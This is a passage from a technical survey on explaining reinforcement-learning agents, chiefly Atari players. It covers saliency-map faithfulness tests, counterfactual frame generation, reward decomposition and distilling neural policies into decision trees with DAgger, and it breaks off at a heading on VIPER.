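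In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention is meant to change one thing but also disturbs others. Most saliency methods use distortions, though removing a whole object may count as a fat-hand or semantics-preserving intervention. To test a claim about tunnels, Atrey and colleagues prefer a semantics-preserving intervention, which moves the tunnel but leaves it a tunnel. They used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets researchers set the hidden state directly. F then draws the altered frame as usual.

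### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks in Breakout sideways. The tunnel became less salient when they moved it left and more salient when they moved it right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern, nor did mirroring the scene. This is strong evidence against the claim that the agent aims at tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show the map was wrong, because an agent that had learned to use a tunnel in only one place could produce exactly this pattern.

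Their second test used Amidar, a game like Pac-Man in which the player must cover every passage while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to tell where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues altered the score in one of four ways: they reset it to zero every few steps, replaced it with a random number every few steps, fixed it for the whole game, or made it count down from 3,000. They ran 50 samples of 1,000 steps.

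All four changes reduced the agent's reward, to different degrees, mostly because it died earlier. But the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way as in the unaltered game. With object saliency, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix shows that three of the four are significant. All four are still weak, and even the largest accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation.

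The drop in reward suggests that the agent did depend on the score, so the map correctly highlighted it. But the map could not show how the agent used the score, or how badly it would play if the score changed.

The third test concerned Amidar's five enemies, which seemed to viewers to become more salient as they approached the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlations between distance and object saliency ranged from −0.30 to 0.12, with no consistent direction. When Atrey and colleagues changed the enemies' positions, the correlations were all close to zero, so the pattern viewers had seen apparently wasn't there.

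The result for blur maps is less clear than the paper suggests. The paper reports no correlation between enemy distance and saliency for these maps either, but its appendix gives correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies, all statistically significant. Nearer enemies were therefore slightly more salient in ordinary play. Moving the enemies changed saliency significantly for only one of the five, so distance probably wasn't the main cause.

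In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) object that when a hypothesis fails, researchers cannot tell whether the map was faulty or the observer misread it. They also note that this kind of testing takes a lot of human work. Their own tests do not require anyone to interpret the maps.

### Randomising the network's weights

A saliency map that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues introduced a test of this for image classifiers in 2018. The test replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers, computes a new map of the same image and compares it with the original. It then randomises the next layer down as well, and so on to the first. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, treats passing the test as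 necessary but not sufficient, because a map can change with the weights and still be uninformative.

Guided backpropagation fails this test on image classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that it partly reconstructs the image, much as an edge detector would. Rosynski and colleagues dispute this for reinforcement learning. They point out that guided backpropagation showed only weak gradients on the paddle in Breakout, even for a well-trained agent, but strong ones on the submarine in Seaquest. It also exposed programming errors in one branch of their network, which a pure edge detector probably couldn't have done. This is reasonable evidence that the maps depend on the network to some extent, but Rosynski and colleagues judged them by eye, which can't establish how much.

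Huber and colleagues randomised agents that played Ms. Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout, using 1,000 states from each game. They compared five methods that alter the image: Greydanus and colleagues' blur score, SARFA, LIME (which here removes patches of similar pixels), occlusion and RISE. Occlusion covers a small square and records how much the Q-value of the chosen action falls. RISE covers the frame with many random masks and averages the results.

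Most of the maps changed clearly as the weights became random. LIME's maps also changed, except on a measure that compares edges, probably because LIME divides the frame into the same patches every time. The blur score was the main exception, because its maps barely depended on the output layer, which produces the action scores.

The formula suggests why. Let Δh be the change that blurring a region causes in the last hidden layer, and W the weights of the output layer. For these agents, the blur score is

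S = ½‖WΔh‖²

If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean zero, S is on average proportional to ‖Δh‖². A region that strongly disturbs the hidden layer therefore tends to score highly whatever the agent has learned about actions. When Huber and colleagues used only the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on the weights. Replacing the blur with black circles made little difference. The flaw was therefore in adding up all the actions, as Puri and colleagues had already argued.

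Relevance propagation has had mixed results too. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested the SplitLRP variant on an image classifier by randomising its last three layers. The rank order of the pixels hardly changed, with a correlation of about 1.00, although structural similarity fell to around 0.5. The paper also mentions that tests which randomise layers from the top down have important shortcomings. Failing such a test is therefore a reason to be cautious about a method, but it doesn't prove that every map the method produces is wrong.

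### Deleting and restoring pixels

Randomisation tests show whether a map depends on the network, but not whether it ranks the right pixels highest. Zuo and colleagues checked the ranking with deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore the highest-ranked pixels first.

Huber and colleagues used only insertion, because they considered deletion too similar to the way these maps are made. They uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, and measured the area under the resulting curve. A high value means that the first pixels restored most of the agent's output. They ran the test with two kinds of cover, black and random noise, and measured two outputs. One was the Q-value of the chosen action. The other was an estimate of its advantage, which subtracts the average over all actions:

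A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − (1/K) Σ Q(s, b), summing over all K actions b

An object that raises every Q-value equally changes Q but leaves A alone.

Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 settings of the methods before the comparison, to give each a fair chance. These are average results for Ms. Pac-Man, with a random map as a baseline:

| Map | Q-value, black cover | Q-value, noise cover | Advantage, black cover | Advantage, noise cover |
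|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with black squares | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| SARFA with black circles | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blur | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Blur score | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

Occlusion with black squares had the highest Q-value result under black cover but did worse than a random map under noise. Changing the squares to grey reversed this. The results also varied widely between states, and the figure of 3.08 has a standard deviation of 3.2. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps narrowly beat every method in the main comparison when advantage was measured under noise, though grey occlusion and blurred SARFA later did better than the random maps. In Breakout, versions of LIME did best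 on most measures.

Occlusion was generally best at finding what affected the Q-value, and SARFA at finding what affected the choice between actions. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the displayed score, while the other methods often did. The score helps show how well the game is going, but the player doesn't need it to choose a move.

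Huber and colleagues conclude that none of these methods identifies the most relevant region in general. Each measures something narrower, such as which objects' presence affected the choice of action. Huber and colleagues also warn against adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable, because this can produce convincing but wrong maps.

Newer results do not remove the difficulty. In the 2025 comparison by Zuo and colleagues, SARFA had the second-best deletion score of six methods in Seaquest, 7.6 (lower is better), but the second-worst insertion score, 8.7 (higher is better). In their driving simulator, all six methods had deletion scores between 19.8 and 20.9, so the test hardly separated them. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, notes that results depend on the size of the removed patches and on what replaces them. Filling patches with a fixed value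 can distort the comparison, so some researchers now prefer replacements that look like the rest of the data. Atrey and colleagues did something close to this for games when they changed the hidden state and let the game draw the frame.

### Testing the hypotheses that maps suggest

The main defence of saliency maps is that researchers can use them to form hypotheses to test, even if the maps aren't explanations. Atrey and colleagues themselves recommend them as an exploratory tool. On this view, the maps are useful if those hypotheses often survive experiments.

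*Understanding RL Vision* (2020) studied an agent that played CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent collects a coin at the end of each randomly generated level. The researchers traced the agent's estimate of success back to a hidden layer and found features that seemed to detect buzzsaws, enemies and coins. They then edited the weights by hand to stop the agent from detecting buzzsaws.

Editing the agent raised failures caused by buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76% over 10,000 levels, with no measurable effect on its other abilities, so the feature clearly mattered. But when the researchers left the agent unedited and made the buzzsaws invisible, it hit them in 32.20% of levels. The edited agent must have had some other way of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis missed. Maps and highlighted features may well be right about what they include but leave out much of the mechanism.

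In November 2025, Beylier and colleagues turned this approach into a measurement. They track the relevance of each object through training, which gives an "attention trajectory", and then check whether the agent's behaviour matches. "Attention" here means relevance in a saliency map, not a component of the network. They compared Breakout agents trained with four algorithms on identical networks. DQN and QR-DQN learn to estimate returns for each action, while A2C and PPO learn action probabilities and an estimate of the state's value. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the relevance in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, but only about 20% in the A2C and PPO agents.

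If these figures reflect real reliance, changing the bricks should harm the first pair more. Beylier and colleagues recoloured them and measured the relative change in reward:

Δr = (r_changed − r_normal) ÷ r_normal

For DQN and QR-DQN, Δr approached −1 during training, meaning the agents lost almost all their reward. For A2C and PPO, Δr stayed near 0. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

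This is some of the best evidence that saliency can show what an agent relies on. Recoloured bricks are unfamiliar to all the agents, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain why only some of them failed. The result also held with gradient and perturbation maps. The researchers used the same frames throughout training, so changes in the profile had to come from changes in the weights, which partly answers the concern about edge detection. The experiment still doesn't show how the bricks influence a particular move.

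In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues added another ball to Pong. In one version, the agent earned points for hitting this ball with the paddle, and in the other it earned nothing. They then gave trained agents 100 trials in which the agents could reach only one of the two balls. The agents usually went for the ball with more relevance, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours. The extra ball still had some relevance for agents that earned nothing from it, and they sometimes went for it.

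The method requires someone to label the objects in advance, so it can miss anything without a label. Distances and speeds are especially hard to label, although a Breakout player needs to know how fast the ball is moving.

Some scores for saliency maps don't test whether the maps are faithful. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares highlighted pixels with the pixels that matter for the task. Its agent reached an area under the curve of 0.908, against 0.833 and 0.862 for two others. This is a useful comparison of agents if the maps are accurate, but it can't show that they are, because an agent that relied on the background would score badly even with a faithful map.

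### An Atari machine with known wiring

Nobody has an independent list of the pixels that a trained network relies on, so its saliency maps can't be checked against a known answer. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, June 2026) presents two new software versions of the Atari 2600, a system for which explanations can be checked this way. Both versions exactly match a standard emulator on all 64 supported games, in every byte of memory and every pixel. Because the console's wiring is fully known, a researcher can trace how the joystick, the memory and the game program produce a pixel, and compare an explanation with the result.

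An earlier study gives reason to worry about the result of such a check. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor family that the Atari uses. Even with perfect data, the methods produced patterns that looked meaningful but did not reveal how the chip was organised.

Many saliency methods need gradients, which an ordinary computer does not provide because its operations switch abruptly between values. Maier and colleagues therefore rewrote those operations. For example, reading the byte at address a from memory r becomes a sum:

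read(r, a) = Σ [i = a] rᵢ = rₐ

The bracket is 1 at the right address and 0 everywhere else. The result is the same as an ordinary read, but it now has a derivative, which is 1 for the byte that the machine read and 0 for the others. For an abrupt choice, such as whether the program jumps to another instruction, they combine the exact value with a smooth approximation:

soft + sg(hard − soft)

Here sg makes the gradient calculation treat the bracket as a constant, so the value is exactly the hard one, while the gradient comes from the soft one. The game runs exactly as it should, but the gradients are substitutes for the machine's true derivatives.

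Maier and colleagues studied Space Invaders, where the joystick moves a cannon. An ordinary gradient from the joystick to the screen is zero everywhere because the cannon's position is a whole-number index, so a saliency map based on it would wrongly indicate that the joystick has no effect. After they made the position differentiable, all of the gradient for "right" fell on the cannon. In the reverse calculation, "right" and "left" had equal and opposite effects on moving the cannon right, and "up" and "down" had none, which matches how the joystick controls the cannon.

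So far, this answer key covers only how the console turns a joystick movement into a picture, not how an agent's network turns that picture into its next action. Maier and colleagues leave studying a learned agent and ranking explanation methods to future work. A method that did well on the console might do worse on a network, where the function of a single Atari byte can be spread across many weights. For trained agents, the closest substitute is still a cue that researchers plant themselves, like the hint pixels of Greydanus and colleagues.

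## Can a decision be explained by its alternatives and consequences?

A saliency map may highlight a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done without the ghost, or what would have happened if it had turned the other way. Other outcome explanations are meant to answer these questions by generating a similar frame in which the agent acts differently, simulating the results of two actions, or dividing a Q-value into named parts. Researchers have tested generated frames on several agents that act from images. Most of the work on consequences uses small grids or short lists of numbers instead, and some of it requires changes to the agent's training.

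### Searching for a frame that changes the action

For a state s and an alternative action a′, a counterfactual state s′ has to satisfy

π(s′) = a′, with s′ as close to s as possible

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pac-Man. The agent doesn't take the shortest route to a pill in the top right corner, perhaps because of a ghost or because it never learned the route. In the counterfactual state, the ghost is gone and the agent goes right, which suggests the ghost was the reason.

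Changing individual pixels until the action changes rarely produces a useful picture. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson, Khanna and colleagues tried an existing pixel-based method on Atari frames, but the results were either identical to the original or full of "snow". So they trained a network to generate whole frames instead. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this the first method for generating counterfactuals for reinforcement learning agents.

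The method splits the agent's network in two. The earlier layers turn the input frame s into a vector z of 256 numbers, and the last layer turns z into action probabilities π(z). A separate encoder E compresses the frame to 16 numbers, and a generator G redraws it from E(s) and π(z). With only these parts, G would not use π(z), because E(s) could contain everything needed to redraw the frame. A third network is therefore trained to predict the action probabilities from E(s), and the encoder is trained to make these predictions as uncertain as possible. E(s) then keeps the parts of the scene that don't affect the action, and G has to get the rest from π(z).

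To draw a counterfactual, it isn't enough to set the probability of a′ to 1, since the agent may never produce such an output and G would draw something unrealistic. Olson and colleagues instead map z to a code w of 128 numbers, trained so that small movements still correspond to plausible internal states of the agent. Starting from the code w₀ of the current frame, they search for the w that minimises

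‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′))

The first term keeps the code close to the original, and the second falls as a′ becomes more likely. The new code gives new action probabilities, and G combines these with E(s) to generate s′.

The last step is the weak point. The search finds an internal code that favours a′, but the training doesn't force the agent to choose a′ when it sees the finished picture. The picture may also be impossible. People rated the frames as fairly realistic (4.00 out of 6 on average, against 4.97 for real frames), but one Seaquest frame contains two submarines, which never happened in the training data. Small objects such as shots sometimes disappear, and a user can't tell whether the agent's choice depended on their absence or the generator just failed to draw them.

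Using only real frames avoids impossible pictures. Olson and colleagues also searched 25 million recorded frames for the one where the agent acted differently and z was closest to the original frame's. But the best match often differed greatly from the original, with many enemies added or removed, or even a new game.

There is some good evidence that generated frames reflect what an agent uses. Olson and colleagues trained a Space Invaders agent with its own ship hidden. The ship stayed where it was in every counterfactual state they generated for this agent. Huber and colleagues' method also left the ship in place for this agent but moved it for a normal one. This is an easy case because the agent cannot see the ship at all, but most questions concern how an agent uses something it does see.

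### Translating frames between actions

GANterfactual-RL treats the problem as image translation, like turning photographs of horses into zebras. All the frames in which the agent chooses "left" form one group, those in which it chooses "right" form another, and a generator learns to move a frame between groups. A second network, the discriminator, pushes the generator to draw frames that look real and that belong to the group for a′. A further part of the loss requires that translating the result back restores the original:

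G(G(s, a′), a) ≈ s

This discourages unnecessary changes. The method needs only frames labelled with the agent's actions, so it works without access to the network.

Huber and colleagues sampled 400,000 frames for each agent. For Pac-Man, they removed duplicates and balanced the actions. Skipping these steps for one agent reduced validity from 59% to 45%. Validity is the share of generated frames on which the agent chooses a′. They also measured sparsity, the share of pixel values that stay the same.

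| Agent | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | Unchanged, GANterfactual-RL | Unchanged, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual rewards | 59% | 28% | 73% | 33% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for power pills | 49% | 20% | 70% | 32% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for survival | 46% | 20% | 45% | 32% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% | 97% | 89% |
| Space Invaders, ship hidden | 53% | 17% | 96% | 94% |

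Proximity, which is 1 minus the average change in pixel value, was at least 0.992 for both methods and hardly separates them.

The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents six, so acting at random would produce the desired action about 20% of the time in Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders. The older method does only slightly better than that for four of the five agents. GANterfactual-RL is clearly better, but 30% to 54% of its frames still don't lead to the action in the caption. A user who trusts such a frame learns something false about the agent. The obvious precaution is to run the agent on each frame and discard the frames that fail.

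Even that check is flawed here. The agents take in four frames at a time, but the generator produces only the latest one, and Huber and colleagues copy it four times before giving it to the agent. The copies show no motion, so in Pong, for example, the ball would appear stationary.

### Restricting changes to salient regions

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generate all four frames, and use a saliency map to guide the changes. With m as the map, their generator pays a penalty for altering anything the map marks as unimportant:

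L = ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁

The generator also learns to predict the saliency map of the new frames, and its training runs these frames through the agent itself to check the action. This requires access to the agent's weights, which GANterfactual-RL doesn't need.

Samadi and colleagues compared the three methods in two driving simulators and three Atari games. The table gives their results for agents trained with DQN. FID compares the features of generated frames with those of real ones, and a lower value means more realistic frames.

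| Environment | Validity, SAFE-RL | Validity, GANterfactual-RL | Validity, Olson and colleagues | FID, SAFE-RL | FID, GANterfactual-RL | FID, Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100% | 73.9% | 99.8% | 1.282 | 1.353 | 2.049 |
| Pong | 94.3% | 66.3% | 91.8% | 0.225 | 0.181 | 0.178 |
| Space Invaders | 46.0% | 29.6% | 100% | 0.064 | 4.683 | 0.445 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 41.6% | 37.0% | 100% | 0.188 | 2.238 | 2.449 |

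Samadi and colleagues found that the oldest method, despite its two scores of 100%, had overfitted and was drawing repeated scenes. If one scene always makes the agent go left, a generator can score perfectly by drawing it every time, without explaining the frame the user asked about. In Ms. Pac-Man, the oldest method altered 90% of the pixels, compared with 56% for SAFE-RL. The oldest method's validity in that game is far from the 20–28% that Huber and colleagues measured on their Pac-Man agents, so validity scores from different papers aren't comparable.

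SAFE-RL's advantage in realism is also inconsistent. For a Space Invaders agent trained with PPO, its FID was 7.129, the worst of the three methods, while the oldest method scored 0.180.

A test on the highway agent separates the effects of the two saliency terms. Without either term, validity was 77.4% and the generator altered 78.2% of the pixels. The penalty for changes outside the saliency map, used alone, cut the altered pixels to 55.5% but raised validity only to 81.4%. Predicting the new saliency map, used alone, raised validity to 94.5% but left 77.1% of the pixels altered. With both terms, validity reached 100%, with 57.9% of the pixels altered.

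Errors in the saliency map also carry over to the explanation. If the map misses an object, the generator may leave that object unchanged, and the user may conclude that it doesn't matter. A frame can also change too much at once. To make the highway agent slow down instead of speeding up, SAFE-RL surrounded its car with others in every lane. Samadi and colleagues take this and similar frames as a sign that the policy is rational. But the car in front might have been enough to make the agent slow down, which could be tested by removing the others one by one in the simulator.

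Some agents already learn a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) trains a second one on the same data in reverse order, so that it predicts the previous state. When a user would have preferred another action, the forward model predicts that action's result, and the reverse model draws a state that could have led to it. The agent saw images of a 7×7 area in a simple two-dimensional world. The reverse model has to be trained alongside the agent. Its training measures how accurately it draws earlier states, but not whether the agent would choose the preferred action in them.

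*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (August 2026) still described counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning as limited to simplified environments such as grids and Atari games. The driving simulators above are also fairly simple, drawing cars as coloured boxes.

### Playing out the other action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduces COViz, which keeps the situation fixed and changes the agent's action, whereas a generated frame changes the situation and lets the agent choose. At each step, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, lets the policy continue for seven steps, and then resets the simulator so that the agent can take its preferred action. The user watches both futures in one video, with the car from the alternative future shown in red.

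There are too many such pairs to watch, so COViz can rank them by how much the two futures differ in value after k steps:

I(s) = |V(chosen future) − V(alternative future)|

The method needs a resettable simulator and an agent that ranks its actions. It should work for an Atari agent because it doesn't depend on the kind of input the network takes, but the agents in this experiment took a 5×5 array of numbers from a highway simulator instead of images.

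The main weakness is that the agent can easily undo a single action. When Amitai and colleagues selected states with large differences between Q-values, the agents tended to return to their original path immediately, so the two videos were almost identical. A viewer could easily conclude that the decision had not mattered. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain agents, can hold the alternative action for a chosen period. This makes the difference visible, but the behaviour shown is less like what the agent would do.

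Chance events can also make the two futures differ. If a car brakes in only one of them, the viewer may blame the agent's action for a resulting collision. *Look Back* (2026) addresses this problem in training agents rather than explaining them. Its counterfactual world models keep the chance events the same and change only the action. In one experiment, using 128×64 images from the Chrome dinosaur game, a model trained on ordinary recorded play could produce such comparisons. They would be a useful addition to COViz.

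### "Why this and not that?"

Users often have their own alternative in mind, and it may be a whole plan. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, take the example of an agent in a grid that goes up and then right, when the user expected it to go right as far as the wall and then up. They turn the user's plan into a policy by adding a bonus to the agent's Q-values:

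Q_user(s, a) = Q(s, a) + B(s, a)

The bonus B is large enough to make the agent choose the user's actions near the current state, and fades with distance d according to exp(−(d/σ)²). At d = 3σ, this factor is about 0.0001, so the agent follows its own policy again. The method then simulates both policies, translates the states into concepts such as "next to a trap", and lists what happens under one policy but not the other.

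Explaining a decision by its alternatives and consequences is closer to an ordinary answer than a heatmap is, but it needs a model of how the environment changes and classifiers for concepts chosen beforehand. Both are easy to supply for a grid but hard for raw images. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest following only the most likely transition at each step, which can also hide the reason for a detour. If each step beside a trap carries a 5% risk of falling in, the most likely path never includes a fall. Simulating the full range of paths, which they mention as an alternative, would avoid this problem.

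To explain why a driving agent chose action A rather than B, *D'BEAST* (2026) searches the agent's training record for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal would make A no longer the preferred action. It then checks whether the agent chooses B without them. B comes from a policy that learned without the bad experiences, or without their penalties, and then failed to reach its goal. The search covers only experiences at the current state and at the states that A or B leads to, so a smaller group elsewhere in the record could have the same effect.

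### The future inside a Q-value

Simulations show what would happen, which may differ from what the agent's training led it to expect. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, record those expectations in a "belief map" H(s, a). For every pair of a state and an action, the map holds the number of future visits that the agent expects after taking a in s, with later visits counting for less. The map changes whenever the Q-value does:

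H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, a* is the best action in the next state s′, and 1(s, a) is a map with a 1 for the current pair and 0 everywhere else. This is the Q-learning rule with visits in place of rewards. If both tables start at zero, the expected visits times their rewards always add up to the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[x] × R[x], summing over all state–action pairs x

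Suppose an agent expects 0.8 visits to a state-action pair worth 5 points and 0.3 visits to one worth −2. Its Q-value is 4.0 − 0.6 = 3.4. An agent that expects 0.68 visits to the first pair and none to the second has the same Q-value, so the expected visits can't be recovered from the Q-value alone. Yau and colleagues prove this in general using two equally good routes, and conclude that the agent has to learn the map of expected visits alongside its Q-values.

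Running a finished agent and counting where it goes shows how the agent behaves now, but not which experiences shaped its estimates. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of recorded play. The agent's map exaggerated the chance of going bust after drawing a card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. A simulation with a fair deck would not have shown this exaggeration.

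The maps have not been applied to pixel input. The experiments cover blackjack, a pole-balancing task divided into 162 states, and a taxi game with 500 states. No map could have an entry for every possible Atari frame, so Yau and colleagues suggest using human concepts instead, such as a pinned piece in chess. With deep networks, H and Q also no longer match exactly, because both start from random weights. Yau and colleagues warn that the map could then misrepresent the agent's intention.

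### Splitting the reward into named parts

Reward decomposition, which Juozapaitis and colleagues proposed as an explanation method in 2019, keeps less information than a belief map but scales better. The designer divides the reward into C types, and the network learns a separate Q-value for each:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q_C(s, a)

The parts share the network's earlier layers and have separate outputs. Each one trains towards its own reward plus its own value at the next step:

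r_c + γQ_c(s′, a*)

The next action a* has to be the one with the highest total. If each part were computed with the next action that maximises that part alone, the parts would describe different futures and their sum would not be the return of any single policy.

Take the Breakout frame from earlier, with Q-values of 4.6 for left, 4.1 for staying and 3.7 for right. Suppose the designer had also added a penalty for losing the ball and separated the lower bricks from the upper ones. The split might look like this (invented figures):

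| Part | Left | Stay | Right | Left minus stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bricks | 3.4 | 3.3 | 3.2 | +0.1 |
| Upper bricks | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| Losing the ball | −0.5 | −1.5 | −1.9 | +1.0 |
| Total | 4.6 | 4.1 | 3.7 | +0.5 |

Moving left earns 0.6 fewer points from the upper bricks but loses 1.0 fewer points to lost balls. The lower bricks make little difference, and without them moving left would still score 0.4 points higher.

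The explanation depends heavily on which reward categories the designer chooses. Amitai and colleagues used reward decomposition on highway agents that earned rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and lost 3 points for a collision. They gave the network three parts, one for each positive reward. If an agent swerved to avoid a crash, the chart would have had no bar for collisions, and a user might have concluded that the agent swerved to earn the lane-change reward.

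These highway agents did not take pixels as input, though the same outputs could be added to a convolutional network. A bigger obstacle is that the agent and its reward function need a special design, as Huber and colleagues point out. If someone retrains an existing Atari agent with this design, the explanation describes the new agent, which may play differently from the old one.

### Which moments decided the game

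Some methods explain an outcome in the everyday sense, such as why the agent lost a game of Pong, instead of its choice of action. EDGE, which Guo, Wu and colleagues published in 2021, needs only recorded episodes. It trains a separate model to predict the final reward from the sequence of states and actions. The model has a readable last stage that gives each time step a weight, and the steps with large weights mattered most for the prediction.

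StateMask (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to replace the agent's actions with random ones at as many steps as possible without changing the total reward. The steps where it keeps the agent's action are the critical ones. The method requires many new games but not access to the agent's weights.

EDGE and StateMask have both been applied to Pong, so they can handle image-based agents, but neither explains why the agent moved up rather than down. EDGE can also confuse a sign of defeat with its cause. A frame in which the ball has already passed the paddle predicts the lost point perfectly, although no action could then prevent the loss. StateMask avoids this mistake because a random action at that moment doesn't change the outcome. However, it may overlook a decision that the agent could have made equally well a few steps later.

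Replaying alternatives can test whether a supposedly important stretch of play was good. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) does this for Acrobot and LunarLander, two small control tasks in which the agent normally receives numbers instead of images. It compares two measures for finding the most important trajectory, the classic one based on differences between Q-values and a modified one called V-Goal. In Acrobot, every departure from the trajectory picked by V-Goal took longer to reach the goal. Several departures from the classic measure's choice were faster, so the path it ranked as the agent's best was not the best available.

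## How is a neural policy turned into a decision tree?

The simplest method is to run the neural policy, record the states it visits and the actions it takes, and fit a decision tree to the record. Because the tree's mistakes affect which states it visits next, the better methods also change which states go into the training data and how much weight each one gets.

### From model compression to policy distillation

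Training one model on another's outputs began as a way to save computing power. In 2006, Buciluă and colleagues trained a single small model to reproduce the outputs of a large collection of models, and Hinton and colleagues later named the technique distillation. *Policy Distillation* (Rusu, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2015) applied it to reinforcement learning. It trained smaller student networks on the outputs of teacher agents that estimated Q-values from Atari images, and the students took the same images as input.

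Rusu and colleagues compared three training targets for the student: all the teacher's Q-values, only its best action, and action probabilities. They computed the probabilities by dividing the Q-values by a number called the temperature and applying the softmax. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between actions, and they chose 0.01. In the Breakout frame with Q-values of 4.6, 4.1 and 3.7, "left" then has a probability of almost exactly 1. If "stay" had scored 4.59, "left" would get 0.73 and "stay" 0.27, so the training target would show that the choice between them hardly matters.

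In Breakout, students trained on the teacher's Q-values reached 34% of its score, those trained on its best action 78%, and those trained on its action probabilities 95%. Copying Q-values works badly because the two highest are often so close that a tiny error can change which action the student chooses.

Student networks with a quarter of the teacher's weights averaged 108% of its score over ten games. Those with 7% of the weights averaged 102%, and those with 4% averaged 84%. Even the smallest of these networks has about 62,000 weights, too many for a person to read. But the result suggests that a finished policy can be much simpler than the network that learned it, which is encouraging for attempts to write it as a tree.

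### Why copying recorded play can fail

Suppose a surrogate picks the wrong action in 0.1% of the states that the teacher visits. A mistake may lead to a state that the teacher never visited, where the surrogate has no training data and is likely to go wrong again. In the worst case, every action after the first mistake is wrong, and the surrogate makes about 368 mistakes on average in an episode of 1,000 steps. It would average one if its mistakes didn't affect which states it visited.

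Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the general bound. If the surrogate's error rate on the teacher's states is ε and an episode lasts T steps, the extra cost can grow as

T²ε

rather than Tε, when each step costs at most 1.

"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" shows that a controller trained to copy a teacher can fail in situations the teacher rarely or never encountered. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a linear controller learned to steer from a 25×19 colour image by copying a human driver. Training on more of the driver's laps did not make the kart fall off the track less often, because the laps were similar and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped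 well before an obstacle. The controller that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no examples of what to do there.

Copying can still work. Rusu and colleagues trained student networks only on their teachers' play. The teachers took 5% of their actions at random, which added variety, and each student learned from 500 hours of play, or about 27 million steps. The students were also flexible enough to make few errors. A small tree has to simplify the policy much more, so its errors matter more.

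### DAgger: recording the surrogate's own states

Ross and colleagues fixed the problem with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Let the teacher play, and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Train a surrogate on the record.
3. Let the surrogate play, and record the states it reaches.
4. Label each of these states with the action the teacher would have taken there, and add them to the record.
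5. Train a new surrogate on the whole record, and repeat from step 3.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

The surrogate's actions determine which states the game reaches, but the teacher always provides the correct action for each one. This suits neural teachers because running the network on any state takes very little computation.

In Super Tux Kart, the controller no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger's controller travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 long. Letting the expert take some of the actions in early rounds raised this average slightly, to 3,030, probably because Mario spent less time stuck in one place and the training data became more varied.

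With enough rounds and data, and a suitable loss function, the number of mistakes grows as Tε instead of T²ε, where ε is the error of the best available surrogate on all the collected states. If no small tree can represent the teacher's policy, ε stays high and further rounds don't help.

### VIPER: giving critical states more weight

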